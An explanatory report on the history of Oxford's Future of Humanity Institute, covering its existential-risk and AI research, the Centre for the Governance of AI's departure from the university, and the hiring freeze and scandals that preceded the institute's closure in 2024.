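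In *Probing the improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered a different problem, that an argument for a very small risk may be mistaken. Physicists had argued that a particle accelerator had only a minute chance of destroying the planet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the figure that the argument gave. The example illustrates why a very small estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and doesn't suggest that accelerators are dangerous.

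### Jobs, expert surveys and an epidemic

*The future of employment*, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, the most famous number connected with FHI. The paper circulated from 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those 70, using official descriptions of how much each job depends on things computers did badly, such as fine handiwork, originality and persuasion. The model gave a probability of automation for all 702 American occupations in the study.

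Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers might be technically able to perform, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict how many employers would find it worthwhile to use them or what new jobs would appear. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood, and many people read it as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. The estimate also depends heavily on the 70 initial judgements, which the model extends to the other occupations.

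How much credit FHI deserves for this work is debatable. It came out of the Oxford Martin School's technology programme, which Bostrom directed and which partly funded FHI, and later continued at other Martin School programmes. The work is empirical research on present systems, but it developed largely outside the Faculty of Philosophy.

FHI's surveys of AI researchers were more clearly its own work. It ran one in 2011, and Vincent Müller and Bostrom followed with a larger one in 2012 and 2013. About 170 people replied to the second survey, and the typical respondent saw a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by some time between 2040 and 2050. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues, several of them at FHI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 replies, and the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform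 people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, at 5%.

When the researchers asked in the same survey about automating every job instead of every task, the estimate rose from 45 years to about 120. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a group with a settled view would not have given such different answers. Sandberg writes that the surveys found little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt experts' forecasts, though he thinks their attitudes are worth knowing.

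Grace continued the series outside FHI, with rounds in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, the latest that Sandberg cites, had 2,778 respondents and moved the 50% date to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. At least 38% of those asked put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. They answered in autumn 2023, before any of the models in the shutdown tests existed, so 2047 is not a current forecast.

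FHI's biosecurity researchers began studying COVID-19 early in 2020. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2021), by Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and colleagues, compared 41 countries between January and the end of May 2020. Governments had introduced different measures on different dates, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate from later cases and deaths how much each one had slowed the virus's spread. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people, and closing face-to-face businesses each had a large effect. Adding a stay-at-home order made comparatively little further difference.

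The study covered only the first wave, and it could not separate the effects of closing schools and universities because most governments closed both at about the same time. Still, it answered a question that ministers were asking that month. Sandberg ranks it among the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*, but gives no source. It is the clearest example of empirical policy work in FHI's research. FHI's AI governance programme also produced studies of this kind, including one of China's AI capabilities.

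### The technical reports by kind

A few famous papers may misrepresent an institute's day-to-day work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists all 26 of its technical reports, from 2008 to 2024. FHI did not sort the reports by kind, so the count below is new. It is based mostly on their titles and leaves out Sandberg's final report.

| Kind of question | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
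| Conceptual or formal | 14 | A model of an AI race; a theory of decisions for agents unsure who or where they are |
| Policy design | 6 | A British institute for biological security; systemic risk in insurance |
| Empirical | 4 | A survey on machine intelligence; predicting people's considered judgements with machine learning |
| Normative | 1 | How to act when unsure which moral theory is right |

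Several labels are debatable. The 2008 "roadmap" for whole brain emulation (copying a brain's structure into software) counts here as formal because it works out what the technology would require, but it also reviews a lot of neuroscience. Bostrom's paper on whether AI developers should share their work counts as policy design but could also count as conceptual. Formal reports are the largest group however these cases are classified.

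The list is a poor sample of everything FHI wrote. The institute used technical reports for work that was too short, too technical or too far from the mainstream for a journal, so formal notes are overrepresented. The list probably includes only one normative report because moral philosophers had journals willing to take their papers. The same page has 13 other papers from FHI's old website, at least five of which concern government policy.

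Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI employed to work on technical AI safety, wrote or co-wrote six of the 14 formal reports, and Drexler wrote three. Most of FHI's abstract reports therefore came from people whose work was closer to mathematics or engineering than to philosophy, which makes it harder to attribute the institute's abstraction to its host faculty.

### Objections to the method

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the whole field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call its dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and argue that it ties the study of extinction to one unusual moral outlook, in which humanity's purpose is to develop advanced technology and fill space with happy lives. For example, because existential risk includes lost potential, a peaceful society that never left Earth might count as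 a catastrophe, depending on what one thinks humanity's potential was.

Cremer and Kemp also say that the field neglects established methods of risk assessment and could be used to justify dangerous measures. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) could prompt the second worry. It argues that some future technology may make devastation almost certain unless the world coordinates far better, and it considers worldwide surveillance as one safeguard. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the far future. They also want many more kinds of people to have a say in which risks the public should accept.

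FHI's work partly answers these objections. Bostrom's discussion of people already alive shows that extinction would be a disaster on nearly any moral view, and much of the research therefore does not need the techno-utopian outlook, though this reply fails when the concern is lost potential rather than extinction. Bostrom and others at FHI also took moral disagreement seriously, and imagined a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. But a single thinker chooses the delegates, and the public has no part in it. Bostrom and colleagues did ask whether everyone affected by a risky action should have a vote, but left the question open. After FHI closed, Sandberg conceded that its shared model of the future may have needed "more constant challenge".

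Another objection concerns the arithmetic of astronomical waste. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad points out that people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century, while the benefit Bostrom describes depends on surviving all the later ones too. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity will complete four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five. The gain is also one century if the risk is 2% or 50% per century, and halving this century's risk gains half a century. These benefits are large, but far smaller than 10 million years. Thorstad has also objected that such estimates assume humanity will grow to fill all the room available to it.

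The usual reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, in which its technology is powerful enough to destroy it but it has not yet learned to manage that power. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, humanity could expect about a million further centuries. Reducing the risk now by one percentage point would then add about 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, so the estimated value of reducing it would again be astronomical.

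The argument therefore depends on the danger falling very far and staying low for a very long time. FHI's estimate of the natural extinction rate gives this some support, because people may be able to reduce the danger if most of it comes from human activity, but the estimate provides no evidence that they will.

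## Why did the AI governance programme leave the university?

From 2017 to 2021, a team at FHI, within the Faculty of Philosophy, studied the politics and regulation of AI. Most of them then continued this work outside the university. Their move is the closest thing in the record to a test of whether being in a philosophy faculty discouraged empirical policy work, but almost all the evidence about it comes from the people who left and from Sandberg.

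The team's founder, Allan Dafoe, was a political scientist at Yale. A speaker introduction from those years describes his research on why liberal states rarely fight each other, honour and reputation as motives for war, and new methods of causal inference. He started a group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, then joined FHI the next year and launched the Governance of AI Program there. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. According to Sandberg, it grew into FHI's largest team.

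FHI had first approached the subject more abstractly. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had built a mathematical model of a race between AI developers, in which a winner-takes-all prize could push competitors to put speed ahead of caution. A government can use such a model to understand why developers might cut corners, but not to find out whether Chinese companies have the chips to compete or which American laws could slow the race. Answering those questions requires documents and data, which political scientists are trained to use.

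### The 2018 research agenda

In his 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe described the problem as how to devise global norms, policies and institutions that make it most likely that advanced AI will be beneficial. He divided research on it into three clusters. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the abstract of a talk he gave at CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, lists some of the questions in each. In later slides, Dafoe (2019) added policy as a fourth heading. The last column uses the labels set out earlier, not Dafoe's own.

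| Part of the agenda | Typical questions | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | How fast is AI improving, what does progress depend on, and can anyone forecast it? | Mostly empirical, with some conceptual work on what makes a technology strategically important |
| AI politics | Who are the main actors, what do they want, and how could they avoid an arms race? | Empirical on actors and interests; formal or policy design on avoiding a race |
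| Ideal governance | Which values should guide the transition to advanced AI, and which institutions would serve them? | Normative on values; policy design on institutions |
| Policy (added by 2019) | Which steps now would serve the long-term goals? | Policy design |

Only the values half of ideal governance is clearly normative. The Stanford abstract states that the work must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise". Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) records that Dafoe also presented the agenda at the Oxford politics department's international relations seminar that October.

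FHI's largest team planned largely empirical research, but its agenda had a long time horizon because it was about AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2018.

### Four studies from inside the faculty

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* appeared in March 2018, eight months after the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ding read the plan alongside earlier technology plans and other Chinese-language sources. He compared China with the United States on four things a country needs to develop AI: chips, data, research and a commercial industry. China led only in access to data. It scored 17 on the index Ding built from these measures, and the United States scored 33.

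Ding also disputed the common view that Beijing was directing a single effort, since ministries, local governments and companies were each pursuing their own interests. His index depends on which measures he chose and how he weighted them, so the exact ratio means little. But an official who believed China had already caught up would have had good reason to reconsider.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, came out of a workshop that FHI held in 2017. They looked about five years ahead and considered attacks on computers, physical attacks and attacks on politics, such as automated propaganda. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and sets it off when it recognises the minister's face.

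Brundage and his co-authors concluded that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, enable some new ones, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They wanted policymakers to work closely with engineers, and researchers to think about misuse before they published. The report relied on expert judgement rather than measurement, so its value depends on how accurate its predictions were. Its predictions about computer attacks were fairly accurate. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the past year had seen increasingly notable examples of people using AI for both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

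Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. Asked about machines that could do nearly all economically important work better than a typical person, 34% expected them to be harmful and 26% expected them to be beneficial.

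The median respondent gave a 54% chance that these machines would exist by 2028. The AI researchers in FHI's 2016 survey had given a 50% chance of a similar achievement within about 45 years. Most of the public had probably never thought about the date, so their answer is weak evidence about the technology. The public survey is better evidence that Americans, including many who supported AI, wanted someone to manage it.

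In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues published a proposal for a windfall clause, in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose, with invented terms, that a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output was then about $85 trillion, so the company would owe nothing on its first $850 billion. If it earned $1.7 trillion, it would owe 20% of the other $850 billion, or $170 billion.

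The promise costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely, and it may bring goodwill from staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues examined American corporate law and argued that directors could lawfully make such a promise. It is less clear how it would be enforced, since a company that rich could afford a long court fight or might move its profits elsewhere.

The China report and the survey are empirical policy work, and the other two are policy design. The windfall clause depends on the moral premise that the gains from AI should be widely shared, but most of the research behind it is legal and economic. The team did all four studies while the Faculty of Philosophy hosted it, so the faculty did not prevent this kind of research.

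### Two accounts of the departure

Sandberg writes that the team left in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". GovAI's announcement that year, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a different explanation. It says the changes began when Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both that job and his Oxford post, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his having a post there.

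According to the announcement, GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly for the "much lower administrative overhead". Most of the people in its network also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then, so it had less need to be in Oxford.

Both accounts may be true, since frustration with administration could have made leaving attractive before Dafoe's new job forced the decision. GovAI's account deserves more weight on the immediate cause because it is specific and was written at the time. But GovAI had reason to be polite, because several of its people still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Its announcement does not mention the faculty's hiring freeze, which had begun the year before. Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed, when he could be franker but also had more cause for resentment.

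They also differ on who was responsible. GovAI attributes the refusal to "the university" and doesn't mention the faculty. Any host might have hesitated to let someone run a research centre on AI policy while working for a leading AI developer. But Oxford had let three professors keep joint posts when DeepMind hired a group of the university's machine-learning academics in 2014. Those professors were building AI, whereas Dafoe ran a centre that studied how governments should regulate companies like DeepMind.

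A reader of the announcement immediately asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of DeepMind's parent company. GovAI replied that it had not yet settled how to manage such conflicts of interest, but expected people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear interest. It had planned for Dafoe to be co-leader, but when it relaunched, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. Dafoe left the board in 2024.

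The break was gradual. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the programme's independence to June 2021, while GovAI announced its relaunch on 28 October. According to GovAI, the new nonprofit worked in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team.

### Senior people from other disciplines

Hiring is the administrative problem most relevant to the claim about philosophy. Sandberg reports that FHI could hardly ever appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that the demand for a conventional academic background worked against minorities and at times practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He gives no names or numbers.

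This would have hurt a governance team more than most. A young political scientist might accept two years at FHI as a step towards a permanent job elsewhere, but a professor would want a post at the right grade and colleagues able to judge her work when she came up for promotion. Philosophers are badly placed to judge an economist's work, and an economics department has little reason to create a post for someone who will spend her time in another faculty. This plausibly explains what Sandberg describes, though his account doesn't establish it.

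Dafoe is a partial exception. GovAI describes him as an Oxford associate professor in the international politics of AI when he founded the centre in 2018, so the university gave at least one senior political scientist a post. But relying on such exceptions was risky, because the centre's standing in the university depended on that one appointment.

When it relaunched after the move, GovAI gave prominent roles to other social scientists, including the economist Anton Korinek as head of its work on economics and Robert Trager, who studies international relations, as head of strategic modelling. Both had papers on its publication list from the first half of 2021, before or around the time it left, so they could already work with the team under the old arrangement. Leaving may have made it easier to give them titles and responsibilities.

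Trager later also took a senior post at Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists him as a senior research fellow at the university's Blavatnik School of Government, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and GovAI's lead on international governance. This fits Sandberg's complaint, because Oxford could employ a senior specialist in international relations when the post was in a school of government.

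### GovAI after Oxford

When GovAI left Oxford, it had no legal form of its own, so the Centre for Effective Altruism served as its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a smaller group's money and legal affairs. GovAI did not separate from its sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, until 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI is now a tax-exempt American charity that controls a nonprofit company in Britain. The American charity's board includes Ding, Toby Ord of FHI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator.

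| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| People on its three-month fellowships | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for those fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The figures come from the two annual reports, except the number of fellows in 2023, which is calculated from the growth GovAI reports for 2024. Its 2025 report gives both 74 and 81 as that year's number of fellows, but only 81 matches the increase it claims. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Its 2025 spending was roughly two-thirds of FHI's biggest grant, which was meant to last several years.

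In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London, where it expected to be closer to policymakers and find more people to hire. Much of its policy work now involves helping officials and companies write or carry out rules. Markus Anderljung, its head of policy and research, was a vice-chair for drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. GovAI also lent staff to Britain's technology department and the OECD.

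GovAI's researchers advised AI companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company defines unacceptable risks and explains how it will avoid them. For 2026, GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25% to 50%, open an office in Washington and study how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU.

### The research before and after

GovAI's publication lists for 2021 and 2025 allow a rough comparison. GovAI's review of 2021 lists 24 papers and reports. At least 15 are dated June or earlier, and FHI had put one of the later ones on its website by March, so the list mainly records work done inside the faculty. The count below was made for this report and gives each item one label, based on its title and GovAI's summary.

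| Kind of question | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 11 (46%) | 14 (50%) |
| Policy design | 5 (21%) | 12 (43%) |
| Conceptual or formal | 8 (33%) | 2 (7%) |
| Normative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 28 |

Several items could go in another row, and both lists include papers with many authors, only one or two of them from GovAI. Moving three or four items would change the percentages noticeably, but the 2021 list still wouldn't be philosophical. The empirical share was almost the same in both years, and the large change was from conceptual work to policy design.

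The subjects changed more than the methods. In 2021 the empirical work included a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers and much history and international relations. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951, during which the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan. They found that a radical scheme can win broad support when people face an existential danger, but that this support may be fragile and cynical. Their study resembles the earlier hypothetical example of a historian of nuclear inspections.

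The 2025 list mostly covers systems already in use or close to it. One group ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. Amelia Michael compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and found the totals similar.

GovAI kept FHI's interest in catastrophe. In a 2025 report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti used historical cases and expert forecasts to estimate the effect of AI that enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In his scenario, the share of these graduates with that ability rises by 10 percentage points, and AI also helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Reviewers reached similar central estimates but were all very uncertain.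 FHI's researchers shared this worry, but Righetti attached a probability to it that a regulator could challenge.

### What else changed

GovAI began giving more practical advice before it left the university. Asked about its plans, it said that most of its work had been "fairly foundational", but that more of it had offered concrete advice over the past year or two. It said this was because the field was maturing, governments wanted to regulate AI, and some of its researchers had become more interested in policy. It did not mention the faculty. At the relaunch, GovAI expected its core research to stay largely the same and planned to use its new freedom mainly to train people and build the field.

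Its main funder stayed the same too. Open Philanthropy had paid for FHI's expansion, and by July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, about four-fifths of the funding listed by the EA Forum. It still funded GovAI in 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving. A change in the donor's priorities could have affected the research under either host, but there is no sign that leaving Oxford caused one.

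Dafoe, whose own research was on war and diplomacy, gave up day-to-day control, and many of the 2025 authors joined later. These changes probably explain some of the decline in papers on international relations.

Demand from governments changed most of all. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, just before GovAI left. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a year later Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. A think tank advising on AI regulation had far more clients in 2025 than it could have had in 2019, and many more systems to study. GovAI's growth follows these events more closely than it follows the departure. It named a core team of about ten in October 2021 and had only about 20 staff two years later, but its staff doubled over the next two years.

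Independence still helped GovAI respond faster. After the move, GovAI reported that it had more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design, and it raised $3.8 million during 2021. A team that stayed at FHI could have wanted to do the same research that GovAI did in 2025, but the faculty's freeze would have kept it from hiring the people to do it.

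## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford has never published its reasons for closing FHI. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him. His account is believable, because FHI had grown quickly and its dealings with the Faculty of Philosophy had been difficult for years. But it does not explain why the faculty, which had just received the largest donation in its history, stopped the institute from hiring the people the donation was meant to pay for.

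FHI closed because of a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020 and the faculty's refusal in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. Between those two decisions, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 was published in 2023, but both scandals came too late to have started the freeze.

The fullest account of the closure is *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of his book about people who work to prevent catastrophes. Most of Ough's sources worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions with a short prepared statement. His account is therefore better on what FHI's staff experienced than on what anyone in the faculty was thinking.

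### Growth and friction, 2018 to 2020

Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty of Philosophy in 2018, and several former FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after he arrived. That same year, FHI received a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy and started its Research Scholars Programme. Any chair would have faced a sudden increase in appointments to process, so the timing alone doesn't show whether relations worsened because of Timpson or because of the money.

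By October 2019 FHI had reached what Sandberg calls "maximal density", with about 40 staff and a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors squeezed into Littlegate House. Nearly all of them needed paperwork, such as a contract, a visa or approval for a trip. FHI's own operations staff handled this, but they had to use the faculty's systems and follow the university's rules.

FHI did not always follow those rules. According to Ough, its staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and failed to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. These lapses were minor, but somebody in the faculty office had to sort out each one.

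FHI's staff had the opposite complaint, that following the rules took far too long. Carrick Flynn, an administrator at FHI, dealt with the 308 emails about one small grant. In the EA Forum's discussion of Sandberg's report, he insists that the number is literal. He has first-hand knowledge but is hardly neutral, since he also writes that Oxford killed FHI.

A more serious case came in the first year of the pandemic. FHI researchers had set up a forecasting project that gave officials from several governments tailored analysis and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting work during the first wave, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it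 to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

Some people at FHI believed that obstacles like this led to deaths. Nobody can check that, because the forecasts do not exist and governments might not have acted on them. Kulveit made the more modest complaint to Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and he came to worry that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied. Since he wanted to warn of a second wave, the offer probably came before the freeze, which began late in the year. If so, the university's ordinary procedures were enough to stop the project.

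One FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019 colleagues listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze.

In a 2018 poem about FHI, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom made fun of Oxford's meetings, emails and rules, but also suggested that its "magisterial inefficiency" left room for unusual projects to grow. He later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and restrictions were multiplying.

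### The freeze

From late 2020, FHI could no longer hire new staff or research scholars, or raise money. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while FHI's closing statement attributes both restrictions to the Faculty of Philosophy. Both bodies may have been involved in the freeze, since the faculty shares control of its staffing with its division. FHI sometimes negotiated temporary relaxations of the freeze. Nobody has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what the faculty asked for in return.

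Most contracts at FHI lasted two or three years, so a hiring freeze amounted to a slow closure, whereas it would do limited damage to a department of permanent staff. As a hypothetical example, if FHI had 40 people on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 13 contracts would end each year. If it extended 30% of them, roughly the share Sandberg estimates for its whole history, and replaced nobody, it would have 31 people after one year, 21 after two and 12 after three.

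FHI's actual headcount for each year is not public. According to Ough, by June 2022 it had fallen to its 2017 level, before the largest grant arrived. GovAI's departure in 2021 accounts for some of the drop. Sandberg, who had defended short contracts, admits in his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that they "really bit us" once FHI could not hire.

The freeze also left much of the 2018 grant unspent. An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum claimed that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but apparently inferred this from the size of the grants, part of which may never have reached Oxford. Still, the commenter was right that FHI was not about to run out of money, and right to ask what had gone so wrong by 2020 that FHI and the faculty could not fix it in the next two or three years.

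Every former member of FHI who spoke to Ough believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Sandberg's report, thought a ban on fundraising sounded extremely unusual. The ban may have had an administrative reason. New grants at FHI mostly paid for new people, so an office that could not process the existing appointments had a reason to refuse money for more. The faculty has not said whether that was its reasoning.

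FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. Ough does not date the appeal, but his account places it between the freeze and the summer of 2021. FHI staff told him that Oxford did not welcome it, which is easy to believe, since the donor behind the faculty's largest grant was asking the university's most senior officer to loosen the faculty's control over some of its own staff.

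Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, describes the tone as gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but thought he delegated badly and put too little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed FHI.

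Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but set FHI back administratively by about a year. His remark implies that talks with the faculty had been making progress. It also suggests that the letter, written by someone who wanted FHI to succeed, supported the faculty's own complaints.

FHI had meanwhile moved to Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The move suited its research but placed FHI among organisations that did not have to follow the university's rules. For example, FHI's staff could not use the building's nap room because they were university employees.

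Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI and sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Singh's departure probably hurt FHI more than losing a researcher would have, because she had handled much of the institute's dealings with the faculty's office. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that the institute seemed to be "dying a slow death".

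### FTX and the 1996 email

FHI's prospects briefly seemed to improve that summer. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a prominent effective altruist, was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled to and from his base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few who had doubts about getting involved. In the autumn FTX collapsed, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers.

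Ough writes that the fraud tainted everyone associated with Bankman-Fried, including FHI. Its practical effect on FHI is less clear, because the institute was already under a fundraising freeze and couldn't have taken much of his money. His fortune could perhaps have paid for FHI to continue outside Oxford, but Open Philanthropy was by then supporting GovAI outside the university, so FHI had another possible backer.

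The second scandal concerned an email Bostrom sent in 1996, when he was 23, to a mailing list for the Extropians, an online group that hoped to transform human beings through technology. In a discussion of offensive ways of putting things, he wrote that black people were "more stupid than whites", said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racist slur to describe how most people would hear it. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

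Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom repudiated the email and called it disgusting. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in ability. He added that the question of whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

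That last remark left open part of the claim he was retracting. Some people at FHI disliked the apology, which one former member described to Ough as insensitive. Torres and other critics treated the apology and the email as evidence that longtermism is based on eugenics, the project of improving the human population by influencing who is born.

The charge came up again when FHI closed. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, took its headline from Torres's description of FHI's work. *End of the Future of Humanity*, in Biopolitical Times, lists genetic enhancement, longtermism and effective altruism among "pernicious ideologies".

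The critics can point to some of FHI's research. Enhancement was its main early subject, and in 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom published a paper on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. Choosing between embryos influences who is born, so it is eugenics in a broad sense. But the word also calls to mind governments that sterilised people by force, which is very different from studying what parents might choose to do.

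The charge is weak as a description of FHI's work in general. FHI had wound down most of its enhancement research by about 2010, and the case for preventing pandemics or AI disasters does not depend on any belief about inherited intelligence. The email is evidence of what Bostrom thought at 23, nine years before FHI opened. It has no bearing on whether his colleagues' later arguments were sound, although it may well have put people off working there.

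The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know the institute's status, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. FHI had no one who could negotiate for it. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

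### The last months

FHI's senior staff spent much of this period looking for a way to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom continued to direct the research. This would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main criticism, but it did not happen. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to Physics or leaving the university, as GovAI had done.

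FHI discussed a transfer with Physics, and its staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the plan, though they have offered no public evidence of this. Physics had its own reasons to be cautious, since it would have taken on an institute with few administrators left and a long history of disputes with its host. Leaving Oxford depended less on other people's consent, and GovAI had shown that leaving could work. But Ough reports that staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university.

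In late 2023, within months of the investigation ending, the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk, told him that FHI was closing and said he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't surprised to hear it that way.

FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom called the news a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out". He then resigned from Oxford, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

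A university spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a difficult decision, and thanked its researchers for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future. In its statement to Ough, the university added that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue this work. The university gave no reason for the closure in either statement and did not mention the freeze.

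The Faculty of Philosophy has said even less in public. It has never explained:

- what prompted the freeze, or whether the faculty or the university decided on it;
- what FHI would have had to do to end it;
- why it refused to renew the contracts so soon after the university had cleared Bostrom;
- whether it opposed the transfer to Physics;
- what happened to the unspent money.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

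FHI's remaining staff and some friends held a wake for it in an Oxford pub. In his eulogy, Ord called its death "over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. But some of the proposed causes came too late to start the freeze, and others had existed for years without leading to one.

| Proposed cause | When it began | Could it have led to the freeze in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative load and size | Rose sharply from 2018 | Yes |
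| Different measures of success | FHI's first years, but more marked after 2017 | Yes, indirectly |
| Bostrom's management | Well before 2018 | Yes |
| Ties to effective altruism | From about 2009, closer after the 2021 move | Possibly |
| Collapse of FTX | Autumn 2022 | No |
| Publication of the 1996 email | January 2023 | No |

The email could still have influenced the decision not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says the university told him it had not when he asked. An employer might deny such a link even if there was one, especially after its own investigation had ended in his favour. But FHI had been shrinking for three years by then, and the faculty could easily have decided against rebuilding it without a scandal. The affair probably did more harm by taking the director away when FHI most needed someone to negotiate.

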